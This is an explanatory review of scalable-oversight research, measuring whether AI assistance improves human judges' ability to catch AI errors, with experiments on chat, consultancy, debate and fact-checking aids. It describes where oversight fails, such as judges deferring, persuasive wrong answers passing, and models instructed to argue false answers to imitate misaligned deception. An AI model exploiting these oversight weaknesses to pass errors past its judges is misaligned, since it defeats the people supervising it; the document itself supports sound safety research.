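# Measuring whether AI assistance makes people better or worse judges of AI work

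## What makes someone a better judge of AI work, and how is it measured?

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge the systems' outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People also grade models before release and monitor systems in use for mistakes and harmful actions. A judge is a person who decides whether an AI output is correct or good. Papers also use the terms rater, evaluator and labeler.

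When raters reward confident wrong answers, training produces more of them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that outputs grow longer and more complex with every model generation while the people checking them still work under time pressure, so feedback comes to reward work for looking good. People make mistakes fairly often even on small checking tasks. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people recruited online to check single sentences written by Google's Gemini, using the web if they wished. They were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time on the same sentences.

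One response is to give the judge AI assistance, which in this field means anything an AI produces to help a judge assess an output, from a list of faults to a page of search results. Assistance can supply a missing fact or a persuasive error, and a judge who cannot check the output often cannot check the assistance either. A judge who has become better at telling good work from bad can end up with the same average score as one who has only started agreeing with the AI.

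### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the ability to supervise models reliably, even once they perform at or above a broadly human level. Google DeepMind prefers the name amplified oversight because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also mean handling more outputs.

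Researchers can't score a judge of AI work when nobody can tell whether the answer is right. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looks for a method that lets the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short programs, and people who cannot code then try to get the same performance from it by some other process. Cotra suggests the same arrangement for questions in economics or physics, with people who know very little about the subject, and for translation between English and French, with people who are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other.

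The experts take no part until the end, when they score the result. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any person, except that here the experts can catch their mistakes.

In an early experiment of this kind, Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used the answer key of an existing test in place of the experts. Later experiments have mostly made the same simplifications. They measure whether the judge reaches the right answer, but not whether a model trained on the judge's answers would turn out well.

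Finding non-experts is easier than it sounds, because researchers can take people who could do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts, as a commenter on Cotra's post noted. Many later experiments use one of these two handicaps.

### Kinds of assistance and the usual tests

The simplest assistance is conversation, in which the judge asks an AI questions and uses the replies as they see fit. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an output. In a debate, two AI systems (or two people) argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong about half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Summaries and activity logs condense a long piece of work, such as everything an AI agent did during a task, into something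 a person can read. Fact-checking aids offer some mix of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Routing is more a division of labour than a form of assistance, since a rule sends each item to a person or an AI based on how confident each is.

Three test sets are used repeatedly. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a multiple-choice reading test on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The people who wrote and validated the questions had read the whole passage. People with enough time score 93.5%, but annotators under a tight time limit could answer only half of the questions. This makes QuALITY convenient for sandwiching, since a time limit alone can make a competent reader a non-expert. An experimenter can also hide the passage from the judge and show it to the AI.

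*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, some at school level and some from practice material for professional exams. Judges are limited by their knowledge of the subject, rather than by reading time as in QuALITY.

GPQA consists of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field score 65%, while skilled people from outside it score 34% after more than half an hour per question with web access. Guessing would score 25%. Researchers mostly use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. It keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong, so the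 gap between the groups on this subset is partly due to how the questions were selected.

These tests are becoming less useful as models improve. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) still used two of them in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On the hard part of QuALITY, the majority answer of unaided participants was right 61.1% of the time, while GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 80.6% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, the figures were 44.3% and 68.2%. A sandwiching experiment needs a model that still makes mistakes an expert would catch, and each new generation makes fewer of them. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate test sets for their study, and near-perfect model scores were a common reason for rejecting one.

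### Three comparisons

The basic measure is uplift, which is the judge's accuracy with assistance minus the same kind of judge's accuracy without it. To interpret uplift, a study needs three comparisons: the judge working alone, the AI working alone, and a judge who defers, accepting the AI's answer without an independent check.

The natural baseline, the judge working alone, can be very easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note that when the AI has read a passage and the judge has not, almost any contact with the AI gives the judge new information. The judge is then almost certain to improve, so the improvement does little to show whether one form of assistance is better than another.

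The AI's score on its own is a harder standard. If the assisted judge scores below it, anyone who only wanted correct answers would do better to use the AI without the judge. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a ceiling above both baselines, which is the score someone would get by making the best possible use of the information in both the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation.

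Another weakness of scoring judges by accuracy is that a judge who always defers to the AI can score well. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine an oversight method called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score above 90% and beat most methods that rely on a weak judge's own thinking. Yet it provides no oversight, because the judge would accept any wrong answer the AI gave.

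When the AI gives its own answer, a judge who always defers to it scores exactly what the AI scores alone, so comparing a judge with either baseline gives the same result. The two baselines differ when the AI argues for an assigned side. Always deferring to a consultant scores about 50% however capable the model is, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In a debate, the judge can't simply defer, because the debaters disagree. The baselines also differ when the judge's assistant differs from the model that was scored alone. For example, Shi and colleagues report that their assistants had no web search, although the benchmarked models had it on two of the eight test sets.

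Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing accuracy with a measure of how well a method rewards honesty. They run the method once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with the AI arguing for the false one, record the probability that the judge gives to the AI's side each time, and take the difference of the logarithms. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything produces a score of zero. The measure suits questions about training because the score represents the incentive a model would have to be honest while it is being trained. Most experiments with people report accuracy, though, and the other measures build on it.

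### How accuracy can rise while error detection falls

Let *p* be the share of items on which the AI is right. Then

assisted accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

This is only a weighted average, but it explains many results that seem to conflict. Suppose an unaided judge scores 70% on every kind of item. After seeing the AI's verdict, the judge scores 90% on items where the verdict is right and 30% on items where it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, assisted accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. That is eight points better than the judge alone and two points worse than the AI alone, but the judge now catches 30% of the AI's errors, down from 70%.

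The gain comes entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. In every hundred items, the unaided judge wrongly rejects 24 of the AI's 80 correct answers and wrongly accepts 6 of its 20 errors. The assisted judge wrongly rejects 8 and wrongly accepts 14. Assistance therefore cuts total mistakes from 30 to 22 but lets through more than twice as many AI errors. This may be a good trade for someone who wants clean labels on average, but it is a bad one for someone whose job is to catch a misbehaving system.

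The same judge with the same habits gets quite different results as the AI's accuracy changes:

| AI right | Judge alone | Judge who always defers | Judge shown the verdict | AI errors caught with the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 72% | 30% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 78% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 95% | 87% | 30% |

At *p* = 0.5, the assistance lowers the judge's accuracy by ten points. The judge breaks even when 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 70, which gives *p* = 2/3. Seeing the verdict raises accuracy by 20 points when it is right and lowers it by 40 when it is wrong, so right verdicts must outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one for the assistance to help. The assisted judge beats the AI alone only while *p* is below 3/4. In this example, complementarity therefore exists only between 2/3 and 3/4, and a researcher who happened to test at *p* = 0.7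 would report a success that disappears outside that range.

Results from an experiment by Jain and colleagues fit the formula. The AI was right on 60.5% of the items. Judges who saw its search results and quoted evidence scored 79.3% on the items it got right and 64.0% on the items it got wrong. The weighted average of these scores is 73.3%, which matches the overall accuracy that Jain and colleagues report. Unaided judges scored 71.3% and 61.5% on the same two groups, so this assistance did no measurable harm where the AI was wrong.

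Shi and colleagues found a result closer to the invented case. They had Gemini split each task into subtasks and suggest answers to the ones it was confident about. The majority answer of three judges was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the items Gemini got right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items it got wrong. Anyone who had seen only the overall figures would have reported a small improvement. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions are observational and do not establish that the assistance caused the change.

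Their results also show where the invented example is too simple. Unaided judges were right on only 36.2% of the items that Gemini missed, compared with roughly 78% of those it answered correctly. Questions that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. A low score on AI-wrong items therefore doesn't prove that the AI misled anyone, and should be compared with the score of unaided judges on the same items. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance this way, as doing worse with assistance than without it when the AI is wrong. They count any wrong answer from an assisted judge as under-reliance if the AI was right. Other researchers use the terms more loosely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, gives a definition that counts accepting any incorrect advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone.

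Two biases known from psychology may explain why detection drops. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's suggestion replace one's own checking. It leads people to follow wrong recommendations and to overlook problems the machine failed to flag. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence for what one already believes. It can work for or against the AI, since a judge who starts from the AI's verdict may look for support for it, while a judge who starts from their own mistaken view may dismiss good advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that treats over-reliance as reasonable, because checking takes effort and usually gains nothing if the AI is usually right.

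### Who changed their mind, and was it for the better?

Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right doesn't show why a judge agreed with it. If both give the correct answer, the judge may have followed the AI or may have known the answer anyway. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore ask judges every question twice, before and after showing them the AI's advice. They exclude cases in which the first answer matches the advice, because these can't show whether the judge relied on the AI, and compute two ratios from the rest.

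Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a judge who was at first wrong switched to the correct answer after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a judge who was at first right kept that answer after receiving wrong advice. Both run from 0 to 1, and doing well on both requires telling good advice from bad. A judge who accepts all advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a judge who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

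Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 people who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw the words that most influenced it highlighted in the text. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% with the verdict alone and 38.9% with highlighting, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% with the verdict alone and 69.5% with highlighting, with no significant difference. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance in the first group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

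A self-reliance of 71.9% means that people gave up a correct answer for bad advice 28.1% of the time, almost the same as the 29.6% of the time they gave up a wrong answer for good advice. This is about what one would expect from people who were reluctant to change their minds and had little idea when they should. With highlighting, the rates were 30.6% for bad advice and 38.9% for good advice, so people in that group may have been somewhat able to tell the two apart. The comparison is rough, because the two rates come from different items and people may hold on harder to answers they have good reason for. Still, it shows that a high value on one ratio proves little without the other.

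Two more studies support this. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so reporting only relative AI reliance would have made them look beneficial. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they shifted people towards the AI's advice by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper concludes that the gain is not evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, to study AI advice whose errors follow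 a pattern, which gives people at least some chance of learning when to be wary.

### Confidence and false alarms

Judges usually report how sure they are, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of their judgements that are correct. Bowman and colleagues let people choose among five levels of confidence, from 25%, a pure guess on a four-way question, to 100%. They measured the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy at each level, then averaged the gaps. If people who chose 42% were right 39% of the time, the error for that level was three points. Calibration matters because assistance can raise confidence faster than accuracy, and the resulting error affects any process that uses confidence to weight votes or route items.

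A judge can be well calibrated without knowing which of their answers are wrong. For example, a judge who is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but those statements don't help identify the wrong 30%. Researchers measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the confidence gives no information. Shi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.64 for the degree of agreement among their human judges. They also found that rescaling the scores to improve calibration did not necessarily help identify errors.

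The false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that the judge rejects. It should be reported with the detection rate, the share of flawed outputs that the judge catches, because it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse. In the cases discussed so far, the AI mostly gives an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it, so the danger is that the judge accepts flawed work. When the AI instead critiques another system's work, the danger is that the judge rejects sound work. If the critic found fault with everything, a judge who trusted it would have a detection rate and a false positive rate of 100%.

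Overall accuracy hides this trade-off as well. In one of the test sets that Shi and colleagues used, judges decide whether an AI agent's plan of action is safe. Unaided judges correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for judges with two different kinds of assistance. On safe plans, assistance raised accuracy. Assisted judges therefore raised fewer false alarms but let more dangerous plans through. Which of these matters more depends on what the judgement is for.

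### Design choices that change the result

Two competent experiments on the same form of assistance can disagree because they were set up differently. One important difference is whether each judge answers both before and after seeing the help, or separate groups work with and without it. Asking each judge twice lets researchers calculate the reliance ratios. But Jain and colleagues cite evidence that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance, so these studies may make people look more independent than they would be if they saw the verdict from the start.

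Separate groups avoid this but introduce other differences. Jain and colleagues ran ten groups of about 72 people each at the same time, with nobody in more than one, and repeated their unaided baseline rather than reuse an old one. Unaided accuracy on their full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave of the study to 82.7% in the third, as people from the same pool gained practice, and a change that large could easily be mistaken for an effect of assistance. Bowman and colleagues used the same people in both conditions with different questions. They put the assisted questions first, so that any learning would favor the unaided condition.

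The AI's error rate may affect how people judge its work, as well as the weights in the formula. The classifier in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it also gave participants a far worse adviser than they would meet in practice. Putting a realistic *p* into the formula afterwards assumes that people would treat a more reliable AI the same way, and they may not. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper, draws on earlier research on inspection to argue that people disproportionately miss rare errors. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate. If this is right, accuracy on AI-wrong items falls as *p* rises, and a laboratory result with frequent errors overstates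 the share of errors people would catch in ordinary use.

The errors in the AI work may be natural or planted. Experimenters who plant errors, for instance by telling a model to argue for a false answer, can create as many as they need and know which answers are wrong. Planting is also the only practical way to study a model that misleads on purpose. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the results then depend on current models imitating misaligned behaviour reasonably well. An unconvincing planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Natural errors are the kind judges will meet in practice, but they cluster on hard items and are rare when the model is good.

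Time limits create much of the need for assistance. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer a QuALITY question about a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Part of the AI's help is therefore speed, and an unaided judge with half an hour would need less of it. A fair test of judgement would also compare the time people spend with and without help. In Shi and colleagues' data, large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

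Pay affects how hard people try, and so how much assistance can improve their judgments. Bowman and colleagues paid at least $20 an hour, with nothing extra for correct answers. Schemmer and colleagues paid a base of €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision. Jain and colleagues offered some judges double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus hardly changed overall accuracy, but on items that the AI got wrong, unaided judges scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. The advantage of seeing search results and evidence shrank from six points without the bonus to three and a half with it, and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent benefit of assistance may therefore come from making up for low effort.

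How an AI compares with people also depends on whose judgements a paper counts and whether it combines them. A majority vote of several people is more accurate than the typical individual. In the first wave of the study by Jain and colleagues, the majority was right 80.6% of the time, against 75.1% for individuals. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each of their two groups of five, because those two people beat the model without help and so did not count as non-experts. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to notice when assistance does not help. They also told participants the correct answer after every question. This feedback lets people learn when to trust the AI, but it is not available to someone supervising a system on questions with no known answer.

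Finally, scoring a judgement requires a gold label, the answer treated as correct. The fake hotel reviews had reliable labels because the people who collected them had paid workers to write them. Jain and colleagues used the majority view of three trained fact-checkers for each sentence. Exam questions come with an answer key, but keys contain mistakes. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that the experts' score on GPQA rises from 65% to 74% after discounting questions that the experts identified as flawed in retrospect. Shi and colleagues accepted only test sets whose labels were at least 90% accurate.

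Label errors do the most damage on items where the AI appears to be wrong, which are the items that matter most in oversight research. In a hypothetical test with yes-or-no questions, where the AI and the labels are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the AI disagrees with the label on 9.5% of items. On half of those, the AI is right and the label is wrong, so a judge who correctly sides with the AI is scored as over-reliant. If the AI improves to 99% and the labels stay the same, about five in six of its apparent errors are label errors. Experts can remove much of the problem by rechecking the items where the AI and the label disagree, provided they can still tell which is right.

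## Does talking with the AI help people judge its answers?

Conversation is the easiest form of assistance to provide, because a judge only needs access to a chatbot. In a 2022 experiment, people who chatted with a model answered hard questions more accurately than either they or the model could alone, which was one of the field's most encouraging results. Later experiments with other models and questions have mostly not reproduced this gain. A reanalysis of the 2022 data also suggests that part of the gain required no skill at judging AI work.

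### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues had ten people chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model trained to be a helpful assistant. Five people worked on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and five on QuALITY, the reading test, with a limit of five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it. The results exclude the strongest performer in each group, leaving four people per test.

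| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of the four people chatting | 78.0% | 86.0% |

Chatting with the model raised people's accuracy by 18 percentage points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. They also scored about ten points higher than the model alone on each test, even when the model reasoned step by step twenty times and the researchers kept the reasoning that a separate scoring model rated highest. Experts would still do better on MMLU, with an estimated accuracy of 90%, and so would people with time to read the passages on QuALITY.

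People's confidence rose along with their accuracy. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, and their calibration error doubled from 6 points to 12. On QuALITY, average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, but calibration error fell from 17 points to 7. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those.

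People used the model differently on the two tests. On MMLU, they learned to trust its statements of fact and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before asking the question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. Others asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, people asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real.

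Judges could therefore check the model's answers against the text on QuALITY, but on MMLU they could mostly only compare its answers with one another. Bowman and colleagues give an example in which comparing answers failed. The question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked about two of the styles in separate conversations, and both times the model favoured a democratic or participative style. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

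### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined these conversations to find out where the gain came from. On MMLU, people took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they asked the model nothing, and significantly less accurate when they took more than one turn. Unpublished data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8 turns.

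Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. This strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating what the model wrote. If people had instead exposed the model's mistakes by questioning it, one might expect longer conversations to produce better results.

To see why, let *k* be the share of questions that the judge knows, and suppose the judge can tell which ones these are. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on those questions and *b* its accuracy on the rest, where the judge alone would guess and be right with probability *g*. Then

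judge alone = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

model alone = *ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*

judge who answers or defers = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*

The strategy beats the judge alone by (1 − *k*)(*b* − *g*) (the third line minus the first), which is positive whenever the model does better than guessing on questions the judge doesn't know. It beats the model alone by *k*(1 − *a*) (the third line minus the second), which is the share of all questions that the judge knows and the model gets wrong.

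The table below shows an invented case with 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The judge knows the answers to 43. The earlier model is about as accurate as the one in the 2022 experiment. The stronger model correctly answers the 43 questions the judge knows and many of the other 57.

| | Right on the 43 questions the judge knows | Right on the other 57 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
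| Judge alone | 43 | 14 | 57 |
| Earlier model alone | 25 | 32 | 57 |
| Judge with earlier model | 43 | 32 | 75 |
| Stronger model alone | 43 | 47 | 90 |
| Judge with stronger model | 43 | 47 | 90 |

With the earlier model, the judge scores 75%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues found on MMLU. The match is partly luck, since the example assumes that people are never wrong about what they know and that the model does about equally well on both kinds of question. But the example shows that people could score about this well without any skill at judging the model's answers.

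The judge catches 18 of the earlier model's 43 errors, all of them on questions the judge could have answered without help. The judge catches none of the stronger model's 10 errors, because they all fall on questions where the judge defers to the model. Yet uplift over the judge alone rises from 18 points with the earlier model to 33 with the stronger one, so a study that reported only uplift would show the best result where the judge no longer catches any errors.

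The evidence that people used this strategy is indirect. People tend to ask more about questions they find hard, and hard questions are also the ones they get wrong, so the link between long conversations and wrong answers would probably appear even if they used a different strategy. Recchia and colleagues therefore say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. Better prompting may also have contributed. Bowman and colleagues thought their participants' simple techniques, such as asking for each step of the reasoning, led the model to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer when asked directly.

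Selective deferring also fits the QuALITY results less well. People took 4.5 turns on average whether they ended up right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues argue that deferring selectively would have helped little on this test, because few people would have known the answer when nobody could read the whole story in five minutes. Yet the gain over the model was as large as on MMLU. A plausible reason is that people could check quotations against the story. This makes QuALITY better evidence than MMLU that conversation can help people judge an answer, at least when they have the source in front of them.

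The explanation for this finding changed between versions of the paper. The longer preprint of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier success to people "possessing knowledge absent from models", an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The published abstract instead describes the answer-or-defer strategy and adds that it fails to provide meaningful oversight as models become more capable. The two explanations are compatible, because the strategy only beats the model when the judge knows something the model doesn't. The later one is more specific because it describes what judges do as well as what they know.

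### A larger test with a stronger and a weaker model

If the advantage depends on gaps in the model's knowledge, it should be smaller with a stronger model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides a rough test of this on a much larger scale. In the study, 650 people recruited online answered MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta.

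People who answered mathematics questions with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than the model alone. Across all subjects, people chatting with GPT-4o scored below the model on 57% of questions and above it on 15%. With Llama, they scored below the model on 39% and above it on 44%. Part of this difference arises because nobody can improve on a question that the model always gets right. In physics, people alone scored 46% and Llama alone 62%, while people who tried each question themselves before chatting with Llama scored 73%. As in the 2022 experiment, people with the model scored higher than either alone, although their lead over the model was not quite statistically significant.

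Chatting with the AI usually helped people more than it hurt them. Among people who answered each question first alone and then with the AI, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong. But the benefit depended on the model. On moral reasoning, people alone scored 79%, Llama alone scored 49%, and people who chatted with Llama scored 72% to 74%. The drop from 79% was not statistically significant, but chatting with Llama showed no benefit.

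People with access to GPT-4o can do worse than GPT-4o alone because, as Chang and colleagues found, they often never receive the correct answer from it. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the person the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve the problem.

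In a conversation, a judge who always defers to the AI may score much lower than the AI does alone, because the AI is answering whatever the person typed. So a chat study in which people score lower than the model doesn't show that they judged its answers badly.

### Questions that few judges could answer alone

In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which the answer-or-defer strategy would be of little use. They recruited 192 people online and gave everyone four two-option questions, one each from contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. When the researchers asked it the questions directly beforehand, it got exactly three of each participant's four right.

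Participants gave a probability for each option, talked with the model for as long as they liked without using the web, and then gave their probabilities again. The instructions told them that the model was right most of the time and taught them the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in the 2022 experiment. Half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each option before the conversation. This was meant to counter confirmation bias by making them consider the alternative.

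The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning rather than correct answers. A participant would earn it if GPT-3.5, when told to imitate one of their conversations, improved by at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. Knowing about the bonus did not significantly change accuracy or how far people followed the model. Nobody earned it, although one participant's conversations raised the model's score from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues attributed this gain to long exchanges that got the model to reconsider its first answer, rather than to any new way of checking its claims.

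Before talking with the model, people were right 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, still significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had not seen the two arguments scored 69%, also significantly below the model, while those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. The difference between the two groups was not significant, so seeing both arguments had no reliable overall benefit.

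The results look more favourable when split by whether the model was right. People who had seen both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not on questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on questions it got right. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a large gain on those would have little effect on overall accuracy. If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, the overall four-point gap between the groups would correspond to a gap of about 16 points on the questions the model got wrong.

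People who saw both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer. Starting from 50%, someone who shifted by the average amount would have ended up 74% confident in the model's answer with the arguments and 83% confident without them. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would help people tell right answers from wrong ones, widening the gap between how far they moved towards each, but found no significant evidence of this. The arguments may simply have made people more sceptical of everything the model wrote, which helps when it is wrong. The accuracy gain came from an analysis the team had not planned in advance, so the result needs repeating.

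People who did not see the arguments had better Brier scores, which penalise confident wrong answers. According to the preprint, this was because they mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, and the model was usually right. People can therefore score well by deferring, both on accuracy and on measures that reward well-placed confidence.

The preprint also describes how people reached the right answer when the model had been wrong. Each of the 192 participants saw one such question, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right, fewer than would be expected if they had flipped a coin. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In another 12, people were right because of luck, slips or outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Questioning the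 model therefore worked on only about one in five of the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or that deceived people competently.

The preprint presents this as the first of two full studies, and its abstract reports the gain on questions the model got wrong. The published paper calls it a preliminary experiment, summarises it in two paragraphs and gives only the overall accuracies. It omits the evidence that showing both sides may have helped when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

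### Checking the answer online

The participants in that experiment had little time and no outside source to check the model against. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. The questions covered the same subjects, except that the Lojban ones now tested translation instead of grammar. Experts wrote or checked the questions, and the researchers reworded those from published sources so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine.

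This experiment used open consultancy followed by independent research, without a conversation. Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read a long answer by GPT-4, which explained its reasoning and chose an option, and gave their probabilities again. The instructions warned them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right; it was actually right 75% of the time. Participants then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave their final probabilities.

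Half of the participants also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answer, as six questions to research, each marked with a priority. For example, when they had to translate a sentence about crying at a funeral into Lojban, the guidance was to look up whether the verb in each option meant "cry" or "scream".

The guidance didn't help. Participants with it answered 73% of questions correctly, and those without it 74%. The study had enough people to detect a gain of about eight points, and scores varied so little that a true gain of more than a couple of points is unlikely. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%, and the difference was statistically significant. In the second wave of 39 people, there was no significant difference. The researchers had changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer before the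 second wave, but the smaller group also made any difference harder to detect.

Poor guidance was one likely reason. Experts reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. A judge who followed the list could spend most of the 20 minutes confirming things that were true but irrelevant. This problem can arise whenever a model helps check its own work, because its guidance may omit whatever it missed when answering.

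In both groups, people on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after 20 minutes of their own research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in the second wave, despite the bonus. Confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another followed the guidance, found that the results agreed with the AI's answer, and took this as confirmation. People treated the absence of a contradiction as support, in subjects where they might not have recognised one.

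Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, but their experiment can't fully separate bias from two other explanations. It is reasonable to give some extra trust to an adviser that is right three times out of four when a search turns up nothing against it. The online material may also have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case a judge who had never seen its answer could have made the same mistake. The best test would be to have a large group do the same research without seeing the AI's answer first.

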